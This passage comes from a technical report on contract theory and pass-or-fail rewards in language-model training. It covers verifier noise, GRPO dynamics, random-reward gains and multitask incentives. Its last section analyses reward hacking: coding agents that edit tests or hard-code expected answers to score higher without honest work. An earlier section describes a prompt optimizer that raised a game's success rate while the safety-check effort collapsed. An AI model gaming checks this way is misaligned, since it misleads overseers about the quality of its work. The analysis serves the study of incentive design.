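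The customer's best share is therefore $\sqrt{\tau}$ only if the service would choose the intended model at that share. In Sreenivas and Larson's figures for the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on mathematics problems, $\sqrt{\tau}$ for the larger model is 0.227, but the service switches to it only at a share of 0.367. The customer does best by paying 0.367, which leaves the customer about 44.6 points of value. The best contract for the smaller model pays a share of 0.137 and leaves the customer 37.2 points.

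The fitted curves imply that, at the switching share, the service goes from about 695 tokens and 47% accuracy with the small model to about 592 tokens and 70% accuracy with the large one. Its costs more than triple because each token from the large model costs four times as much. A customer who measured effort in tokens would mistake this increase in effort for a decrease.

### Calibration and learning

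Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to six small open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They used 2,962 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. The curve explained at least 98% of the variation in every case. The estimated accuracy ceilings ran from 50% to 92% on MATH and from 22% to 68% on MMLU-Pro. The models needed between 134 and about 1,000 tokens before accuracy began to rise.

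They then tested whether a service could find its best response without knowing the curves. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trying options and recording what each one earns, stood in for the service for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions. In each round, the algorithm was offered a random share and chose a model and a token budget.

| Pair of models | Test | Predicted switching share | Learned switching share |
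|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | MATH | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | MATH | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Llama 1B and 3B | MMLU-Pro | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| Gemma E2B and E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.410 | 0.409 |

The algorithm settled on the predicted model in cases where the theory predicted no switch. A second bandit algorithm, acting as the customer, tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds against a trained service and ended close to the predicted best share.

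These results show that a profit-seeking program can learn the predicted behaviour from experience. They say less about actual markets. Sreenivas and Larson set the larger model's cost separately for each pair, usually so that a switch would occur, and they gave the service's algorithm inputs that matched the form of the theoretical profit formula. (An algorithm without those inputs showed similar trends but learned more slowly.)

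### Whether more tokens give better answers

The calibration can't show whether longer reasoning helps, because of how Sreenivas and Larson measured accuracy. Each model answered every question once, and its accuracy at a budget of $x$ tokens was the share of questions it answered correctly using at most $x$. That share can't fall as the budget grows. The curve of accuracy against budget also flattens once nearly all the answers are finished, whether or not further thought would have improved them. It fairly describes a service that cuts the model off at a token limit, but not one that makes the model think for longer about the same question.

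Sreenivas and Larson rely on other studies for evidence of diminishing returns, among them Zhou and colleagues' *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), in which accuracy levels off at high token budgets. Gema and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), built tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details.

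On such tasks the condition fails if effort is measured in tokens, for the same reason as with the 20-90-80 verifier. How much this matters depends on how the customer pays. A service paid for results has no reason to use more tokens once accuracy peaks, since the extra tokens cost money and lower its pay, but a service paid per token may well use more.

Ranking actions by cost, as *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* does, doesn't fully restore the condition either. In the Llama example, 170 tokens from the large model cost 3.4 but are too few to produce any correct answers, while 300 tokens from the small model cost 1.5 and give about 29% accuracy. The more expensive action is less accurate, so the condition fails for that pair. But a sensible service would never choose the 170 tokens, and the condition can still hold among the actions it might choose.

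### Contracts for text when costs are unknown

A customer rarely knows what a provider pays to run its models. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, design contracts that get the provider to use its best model for any costs within a known range. These contracts correspond to hypothesis tests, like those in the previous section, but the test has to distinguish the best model from all the cheaper ones at once.

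This correspondence doesn't need the monotone likelihood ratio condition. If the condition holds, the contract with the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed amount when the output reaches a pass mark and nothing otherwise. This is easiest to see when the customer knows only that the best model costs at most 1 more than any other. Under the condition, the second-best model is the most likely of the cheaper models to reach any given pass mark, so a payment large enough to deter the provider from using it also deters the use of the other cheaper models.

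In the earlier example with ten tests and pass rates of 50%, 65% and 80%, the best contract for a customer who knew the costs had two payment levels, with a maximum of 1.46. A customer who knows only that costs are at most 1 should use a simpler but more expensive contract, which pays 2.40 for eight or more passes and nothing otherwise. On actual language-model benchmarks, Saig and colleagues found that allowing for unknown costs made contracts only slightly more expensive.

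Their results also suggest that the monotone likelihood ratio condition fails for scores from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model grades. The optimal contract for those scores had three payment levels instead of a single pass mark.

### Paying for a second check

Careful grading costs money, so a customer may want to start with a cheap check and pay for a better one only when it is worth it. The cheapest contract for the ten-test example paid only for a perfect score. If the program fails one of the first two tests, the customer can skip the other eight because they can't change the payment. A high-effort agent fails at least one of the first two tests 36% of the time, so the customer saves, on average, 36% of the cost of the other eight without weakening the agent's incentive.

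Garbuz and colleagues give the example of a customer who first compiles a program, which is nearly free, and may then pay an expert to review it. Their contract specifies which first results trigger a review and what the agent receives in each case. They define an inspection version of the monotone likelihood ratio condition, which requires better first results to be stronger evidence of effort, and better reviews to be stronger evidence of effort after any given first result. They assume this condition and do not measure it.

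Their version of the monotone likelihood ratio condition doesn't guarantee that the best pair of results is the strongest evidence of high effort. Suppose a good first check is 1.5 times as likely under high effort as under low effort, and a bad first check is half as likely. A good review has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 after a good check and 4 after a bad one. Two good results then have a combined ratio of 1.65, while a bad check followed by a good review has a combined ratio of 2. The condition can hold at both stages even though the program that failed the first check is stronger evidence of high effort.

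This can't happen if the two checks are independent given the agent's effort, because a good review then has the same ratio after any first result. If the condition also holds, a fast algorithm finds the cheapest contract for the highest effort, and that contract pays for only one combination of first result and review. Garbuz and colleagues prove that without either assumption the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. But the problem is hard only when the agent has many possible actions, so if there are only a few models to choose from, the customer can compute the best contract without either assumption.

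Saig and colleagues did this for answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The cheap check was the answer's length, for which they found that the condition fails, as an earlier section explained. Under the best contract, human judges compare each short answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the customer pays \$0.47 if they prefer the short answer. For a long answer, the customer pays \$0.03 without further checks. If a preferred answer is worth \$2 to the customer, this contract gets the provider to use GPT-4o and leaves the customer \$1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without a selective second check.

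For the coding services described earlier, where the condition holds by assumption, the code undergoes two tests, followed by an optional set of eight more. When the extra tests are cheap, the best contract calls for them if both initial tests pass. At a higher price it calls for them if both fail, and at an even higher price it never does.

A second check isn't always worth having. Suppose the better model costs 1 more to run and creates 2 in value, the cheap check reveals nothing, and a full inspection costs 1. The customer pays 1 to the agent and 1 for the inspection, which uses up the 2 in value.

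In theory, a customer who inspects at random can cut inspection costs almost to zero. The customer can inspect half as often, double the payment after an inspection, and repeat this indefinitely. Average pay stays the same while inspection costs keep falling, so no contract is optimal. The customer ends up promising enormous payments that are almost never made, much like Mirrlees's rare, severe punishments. Saig and colleagues rule this out either by not letting the customer commit to an inspection rate or by requiring that an inspection never raise the agent's pay. Random inspection still saves a little under these rules, lowering the total cost in one of their examples from 6.6 to about 6.3 or 6.4.

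### Whether models respond to promised pay

All these contracts work through the provider. A bonus changes the provider's profit, and the provider decides which model to run. Whether the model itself works harder when someone promises it a reward is a separate question.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested this on 60 tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a common slot in several calendars. In half of the runs, the prompt added that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. A small model given one attempt succeeded 90% of the time with the neutral prompt and 87% with the added promise, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.62$). Su also tried spending more, sending the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a bigger token budget and allowing one retry with feedback on any task. Success then rose to 100% with either prompt, and the cost with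 the neutral prompt was nearly five times as high.

The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate effect of promised pay. The models did almost perfectly on three of the four types of task, so only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement. And no one actually paid the model anything. (Su also ran a large simulation in which incentives worked well, but the simulated agent was programmed to respond to them.)

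Language models do respond to payoffs when told to maximize them. Sreenivas and Larson had three larger language models play the service, gave them a record of recent rounds, and told them to maximize profit. All three chose the better model more often as the share rose. But they spent too few tokens, and two chose the expensive model too often at low shares.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies effort that mainly benefits someone else. In its game, an agent can earn 0.35 from its own task, or give that up and incur a cost $k$ to discover a danger facing its partner. In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded exactly when the agent helped, and gave the agent a share $\alpha$ of a team reward of 1. Helping then earns the agent more than its own task only if $\alpha$ exceeds $0.35 + k$. The monotone likelihood ratio condition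 is irrelevant in this version because the agent knows the payoffs and its choice determines the result.

Across nine values of $k$, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to helping very close to the predicted share, with average errors between 0.013 and 0.030. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when the share was 0.05 below that boundary and always helped when it was 0.05 above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where doing so cost it money, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of such cases but in only 15% of those just below the boundary, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger. In some of their explanations, these two models acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

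This generosity depended on the setting. When both agents in the game made their own choices, Fable 5 looked for the danger 56% of the time when looking was free, 6% when it cost 0.15, and never when it cost 0.40. A contract designer therefore can't assume that a model will always maximize its stated payoff or reliably do more than the payoff requires.

Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the prompts to raise the game score. For another model, Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate of looking for the danger fell from 51% to 0.3%, so success was no longer evidence that anyone had made the effort to look. The new prompt relied on a pattern in the original game, where the unsafe option was always the one that looked most valuable. When Malenfant made the pattern random, success fell to 12.5%, and when the least valuable-looking option became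 the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

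## Pass-or-fail rewards in training

A model in training receives no payment, and careful work is no burden to it. This seems to remove the problem that contracts exist to solve. The training objective has no term for effort either. In Liu, Shi and Sun's survey, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the objective contains only expected reward and the KL penalty, which discourages moves towards careful work as well as away from it.

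Even a model with no disutility from effort does not work carefully by default. It produces a mixture of careful and careless outputs, and training makes whichever kind scores higher more common. The reward does not have to compensate the model for effort, but it still has to be higher on average for careful work if training is to encourage it.

### One formula for contracts and training

Suppose a paid agent raises its effort $e$ slightly. Its expected pay is the sum of $w(x)f(x \mid e)$ over all results $x$, so expected pay changes at the rate

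$$\sum_x w(x)\,f_e(x \mid e) = \sum_x f(x \mid e)\,w(x)\,\frac{f_e(x \mid e)}{f(x \mid e)}.$$

The right side is the average of the wage times $f_e/f$, the derivative of the log-probability. That derivative averages zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 at every level of effort. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance, so

$$\frac{d}{de}\,E[w] = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(w(x),\ \frac{\partial}{\partial e}\ln f(x \mid e)\right).$$

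Nothing in this derivation requires a wage or an effort level. Replace the wage with a reward $r(y)$, the results with a model's outputs $y$, and effort with one of the model's parameters, $\theta$:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,E[r] = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(r(y),\ \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\ln \pi_\theta(y)\right).$$

This is the policy gradient, which methods such as GRPO estimate from samples. Adding a constant to every payment or reward changes neither covariance, so a flat wage gives no incentive, and a trainer can subtract the group's average reward without changing the direction of learning. Under the monotone likelihood ratio condition, $f_e/f$ never falls as the result improves. If pay never falls either, the two can't have a negative covariance.

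To see the second formula at work, suppose a model answers carefully with probability $h$ and carelessly otherwise, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of answering carefully. The derivative of the log-probability is then $1-h$ for a careful answer and $-h$ for a careless one, and the covariance is

$$h(1-h)\,(R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}),$$

where $R_{\text{high}}$ and $R_{\text{low}}$ are the average rewards for careful and careless answers. If the model is careful 20% of the time and the averages are 0.60 and 0.45, the result is 0.024, and careful answers become more common. A paid agent would need the difference of 0.15, multiplied by the size of the bonus, to cover its cost of effort. In training, any positive difference points the right way.

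A trainer can make effort count against the model again by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. Suppose careful answers are 2,000 tokens longer and the penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens. Careful work then has to raise the pass rate by more than 0.10. The size of the reward for a pass also matters again, because doubling it halves the relative weight of the penalty. A cap on output length has a similar effect if answers over the limit score zero.

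Other parts of the contract model have no counterpart in training. A model can't turn down the job, so the trainer doesn't have to match what it could get elsewhere. Rewards also cost the trainer nothing, so instead of looking for the cheapest contract, the trainer cares about how fast and reliably the reward improves the model. Training also lacks the agent's foresight, since the policy gradient contains only outputs that the current policy might produce.

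### From effort to a pass

A pass-or-fail verifier satisfies the monotone likelihood ratio condition if effort never lowers the pass rate. The effect of effort on the pass rate depends on whether effort makes a correct answer more likely and whether the verifier passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

Let $a$ be the probability of a correct answer at some level of effort. The verifier passes correct answers at its true positive rate (TPR) and incorrect ones at its false positive rate (FPR). Assume that these rates depend only on whether the answer is correct. Then

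$$P(\text{pass}) = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a) = \text{FPR} + J a, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

The quantity $J$ is Youden's index, which dates from 1950. Subtracting the pass rate under low effort from the pass rate under high effort leaves

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{high}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{low}) = J\,(a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}).$$

If effort raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.6 and $J$ is 0.5, effort raises the pass rate by 0.15. The difference doesn't depend on which kind of error the verifier makes, although the strength of the evidence does:

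| Verifier | TPR | FPR | $J$ | Pass rate, low effort | Pass rate, high effort | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| Fails half of correct answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Makes both kinds of error | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Passes half of incorrect answers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.23 |

If extra effort costs a paid agent 1, the principal must offer a bonus of 6.67 with any of the three imperfect verifiers. But the principal pays 2.00 on average with the verifier whose only errors are failing correct answers, and 5.33 with the one whose only errors are passing incorrect answers.

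A $J$ of 0.5 is realistic for some verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A language model verifier passed 33.6% of incorrect answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50. A rule-based checker passed no incorrect answers and failed 10.4% of correct ones, for a $J$ of about 0.90.

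The assumption behind the formula can fail without anyone trying to cheat. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Suppose it never passes a wrong answer, and passes 90% of correct answers from careless work but only 40% of those from careful work, which it finds in unfamiliar forms. With the same accuracies of 0.3 and 0.6, careless work passes 27% of the time and careful work 24%. The condition fails, although the checker's overall $J$ is positive. (Errors that a model can learn to trigger break the assumption more seriously, and the next section covers them.)

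### What happens as J changes sign

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether a noisy verifier only slows training or can make it fail. They track how GRPO training changes $p$, the probability that a model answers a given prompt incorrectly.

Correct answers earn an average reward equal to the true positive rate, and incorrect ones an average equal to the false positive rate, so the gap is $J$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma(p)$, which makes the gap in average advantage $J/\sigma(p)$. By the covariance formula, the log-odds of an incorrect answer then fall in proportion to $p(1-p)J/\sigma(p)$. Converting from log-odds back to a probability brings in another factor of $p(1-p)$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the result is

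$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,[p(1-p)]^2.$$

Rad and colleagues compare this to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In that equation, a type becomes more common when its fitness is above the population's average.

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone sets the direction. The share of incorrect answers falls toward zero if $J$ is positive, rises toward one if $J$ is negative, and stays the same if $J$ is zero. Learning is also slow when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. With a perfect verifier, learning is about 12 times as fast on a prompt that the model gets right half the time as on one it gets right 5% of the time.

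To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and randomly flipped the test suite's verdicts. After 1,410 training steps, they measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change from start (percentage points) |
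|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction changes at $J = 0$, as the equation predicts, but the speed fits the equation less well. A $J$ of −0.1 should move the model at most a third as fast as a $J$ of 0.3, yet it almost eliminated the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the true $J$ was even lower because failing models wrote longer answers, which ran past the length limit and scored zero even when the approach was sound.

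Training also went worse with the verifier that made only false positives than with the one that made only false negatives, although both had a $J$ of 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast errors shrink late in training, but by their own formulas errors shrink faster at that stage with the verifier that did worse. A better explanation is that early in training, when the model rarely succeeds, a verifier with no false positives passes few answers, and GRPO gives rare passes larger advantages. For a prompt the model solves 12.8% of the time, and groups of eight answers, the gap in average advantage between correct and incorrect answers is about 25% larger with this verifier than with the other.

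### Rate, not fate

According to the equation, training with any positive $J$ eventually reaches the same result as training with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", and estimate that training with a $J$ of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. In their model the delay can be much longer. Late in training, the error rate falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if there are no false negatives, where $t$ is the number of steps, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if there are any. Cutting an already low error rate to a hundredth then takes 100 times as many steps with false negatives, compared with 10 times as many without them.

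The experiment supports the idea only weakly, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended. Rad and colleagues take no position on where those runs would have ended up.

A KL penalty also changes the end point of training. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, given in an earlier section, multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$ when correct answers earn $J$ more on average than incorrect ones. If a model starts at 30% accuracy and $\beta$ is 0.25, it ends at 96% with a perfect verifier but at 76% with a $J$ of 0.5, however long training lasts. This calculation uses raw rewards, but Rad and colleagues show that the end point with a penalty also depends on $J$ under GRPO. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2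 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

Real verifiers rarely make errors independently. A weak test suite passes the same wrong program whenever the model writes it, and a mistake in an answer key makes $J$ negative for that one problem. Models can learn despite some such errors. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the trainers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still went from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without the reversals, presumably because what it learned from the other 60% carried over. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the trainers reversed only 30%.

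*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested natural errors more directly. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 small Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the outputs they wrongly rewarded were programs with real bugs. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the larger test suite scored only 0.20 points higher, and the data rule out a lead of more than about 0.75 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang interprets this as selection among existing errors, with no sign that the model learned to exploit the tests. The runs lasted only 400 steps, and the models in all three families Zhang tried were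 small.

### Behaviour that never appears

In Rad and colleagues' equation, the rate of change is zero when $p$ is exactly 1, so a model that never answers a prompt correctly never starts to learn it. They conclude that this kind of training sharpens ways of reasoning that the model already has and can't create new ones.

In practice, a language model gives almost every output some tiny probability, so the limit comes from sampling. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts contains a correct answer. A perfect verifier doesn't help with the other groups. The equation also treats each prompt separately, which makes the conclusion too strong. Practice on easier problems can make a correct answer to a harder one more likely, and reinforcement can then begin on the harder one.

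Pass-or-fail rewards also treat all correct answers the same. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several approaches give correct answers, the one most common at the start gradually crowds out the others. A quick method that happens to work on the training problems can therefore displace a careful one, even with a perfect verifier.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A perfect verifier ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all answers pass or all fail. For groups of eight, the chance that a group contains both depends on the pass rate $q$:

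$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8.$$

This is 99% when half the answers pass, 57% when a tenth pass, and 8% when one in a hundred passes or one in a hundred fails. The monotone likelihood ratio condition can hold equally well in all these cases.

Groups that contain both passes and failures can also lack a useful signal. If a model is right 1% of the time and the verifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.3, about 95% of groups are mixed. But only 2.6% of the passes are correct answers, so nearly all the differences in reward are noise.

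Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the same problem for rewards of any kind. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the current policy's outputs for a prompt. For a pass-or-fail reward, this is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 when half of the outputs pass and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. The covariance in the gradient formula can't be larger in magnitude than the product of the two standard deviations, so the gradient is close to zero when rewards barely vary.

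Razin and colleagues prove that a gradient that is small at the start of training doesn't grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If that variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound also applies to the time needed to raise true quality when training uses a proxy score.

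They also prove that a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly can improve a policy more slowly than one that ranks them terribly. The perfect model may rank every pair of outputs correctly but give nearly equal scores to all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Another model might rank every pair wrongly except those that include one excellent output, which it scores much higher than any other. The second model can improve the policy quickly, while the first can take arbitrarily long. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with it. In some of them, training on a proxy reward with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

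Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so a reward that works well for training one model can be nearly useless for another. GRPO's division by the standard deviation compensates when rewards within a group differ only slightly, as continuous scores often do, but it can't help when they are all the same.

### When random rewards raise scores

A reward that ignores correctness has a $J$ of 0, so a model should learn nothing from it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an apparent exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer key raised it by 24.1. A reward that was always 0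 changed nothing, as expected. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it already wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code above 95%. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift alone would have added about 10 points. Shao and colleagues also raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, by making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python.

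This explains what changed, but not why random rewards would favour code. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's rule for limiting how far one update can push. With the usual setting, raising a token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain in the training objective. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, the gains were no longer reliable, although some runs still improved by chance. They first offered clipping as a hypothesis, but they present it as the explanation in their revised 2026 abstract.

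Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and random rewards often helped more without clipping. They also calculate that the rest of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than their training runs, because under random rewards the rest of the signal averages out to zero, while a small bias in one direction could add up over hundreds of steps.

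They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. When most of a model's answers are already correct, fewer wrong answers can be rewarded by luck. But in their formulas, the expected damage always equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given. The argument can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why those models improve.

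Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. They then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards produced steady gains and random rewards produced no reliable improvement. They add that the chat format of the prompts lowers the untrained model's score, and that part of the gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to this format. The model is very sensitive to prompts in general. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, Shao and colleagues report a 19.4% improvement from an irrelevant prompt, without any training.

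Memorized answers can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. They took an earlier and a later version of the open model OLMo-2, saved during its original training, and trained them on the same outputs with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the outputs came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the outputs came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. Because both versions received identical outputs and rewards, the difference must come from the models themselves. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had abilities it rarely used, and that almost any training on relevant prompts could bring them out.

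Results varied widely between runs, and the best run took the later version from 13.5% to 80%. Random changes alone can raise average accuracy when a model starts low. Suppose training moves the log-odds of a correct answer up or down by 2 with equal probability. A model that starts at 13.5% then ends at either 54% or 2%, for an average of 28%. The same arithmetic lowers the average for a model that starts above 50%, so it can't explain all the results. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Llama with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable.

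Researchers haven't settled which explanation matters most, and the answer may differ between models. None of the explanations requires the coin toss to contain information about correctness, so the results don't contradict the formula for $J$, which describes only the push that comes from the reward. But they show that a rising score is poor evidence that the verifier is good. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing any new reward on several families of models and comparing it with a random one. Training with the correct answer key raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, which was only 7.7 points more than training with a random reward.

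## Ways to raise the score without doing the work

In most of the examples so far, an agent could only choose how hard to work. A coding agent graded by tests has other options, such as editing the tests or writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Such an exploit can take less effort than honest work and score higher. Adding one to the agent's possible actions is enough to make the monotone likelihood ratio condition fail.

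### An example with an exploit

Suppose an AI service writes programs, and an automatic grader scores each one 0, 1 or 2.

| Action | Cost to agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Honest work | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Exploit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

If the agent could only idle or work, the likelihood ratios would be 0.2, 1.5 and 3, and the condition would hold. The cheapest contract would pay 5 for a score of 2 and nothing otherwise, which averages 1.50 when the agent works. An agent that discovers the exploit collects 3.50 on average under this contract, at a cost of 0.2, so the customer pays more than twice as much and the work isn't done.

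No linear reward makes the agent work honestly here, because the exploit produces a higher average score than honest work and takes less effort. The agent idles when the reward rate is below about 0.22 per point and uses the exploit when it is above that. Raising the rate further increases the exploit's advantage over honest work.

If pay can't fall as the score rises, the contract can only use honest work's advantage in avoiding a score of 0, which it does 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the exploit. To cover honest work's extra cost of 0.8 with this difference of 0.1, the customer must pay 8 for any score above 0, or 7.20 on average. Paying extra for a score of 2 would raise that average. If the contract may pay less for a better score, the customer can pay about 3.11 for a score of 1 and 1.89 for a score of 2, or 2.43 on average.

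But like the earlier bonus paid only for sound reports, that cheaper contract gives the agent a reason to spoil its own results. If the agent can turn a 2 into a 1 for free, it earns 2.29 after costs from the exploit and 1.80 from honest work, so the customer is back to paying 8.

The best contract pays less for a 2 because a 2 is now evidence against honest work. It is three times as likely under honest work as under idleness, but only 0.43 times as likely under honest work as under the exploit. A customer who initially considers the three actions equally likely would put the probability of honest work at 55% after a score of 1 and 27% after a score of 2. A 2 would instead raise the probability of honest work if fewer than a third of the agents that aren't working honestly were exploiting. High scores can therefore start out as good evidence of honest work and become misleading if rewarding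 them makes exploits more common.

The third action is an exploit only if the programs it produces are worth less than their scores indicate, and the table doesn't show whether they are. If the customer valued the scores themselves, the action would be a better way of working that takes less effort, and the customer should welcome it.

Effort doesn't reduce a model's reward in training, so honest work needs only a higher average reward than the alternatives. A pass mark at 1 gives honest work an average reward of 0.9 and the exploit 0.8, but the exploit has the higher average raw score. The harm from training on the raw score may not appear at first. Suppose a model idles 90% of the time, works honestly 9% and exploits 1%, and training maximizes the average raw score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from this starting point. With $\beta = 0.2$, honest work rises to 50% and exploits to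 25%. With $\beta = 0.05$, honest work falls to 2% and exploits make up nearly all the rest.

### Effort that moves to what is measured

An exploit is an extreme case of a general problem that Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. Their example is the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents thought a fixed wage would be better because they feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

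Let $t_1$ be effort on the measured task, $t_2$ effort on the unmeasured one, and $C(t_1, t_2)$ the agent's cost. If the measure of $t_1$ is perfectly accurate, the best rate of pay for it is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the principal of a little more of each task. The fraction, a ratio of second derivatives of the cost, is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. If an extra hour of test preparation is worth 3, an hour of other teaching is worth 4, and the first displaces half an hour of the second, then the best rate is 1 instead of 3. If it displaces three quarters of an hour, the best rate is zero. If the two tasks help each other, the fraction is negative and the rate should be above 3. Noise plays no part in this, so a more accurate test would not solve the problem.

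Holmström and Milgrom also give conditions under which a fixed wage is best. A home remodelling contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and working carefully, which the owner can't. The job is worthless without care, and the contractor will do some work without a bonus. Even a small bonus for timeliness would make the contractor attend only to finishing on time, so the owner should offer none, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result depends on the contractor's willingness to work for a flat wage, which the agent in the report's opening example lacked. A language model that does decent work by default is more like the contractor.

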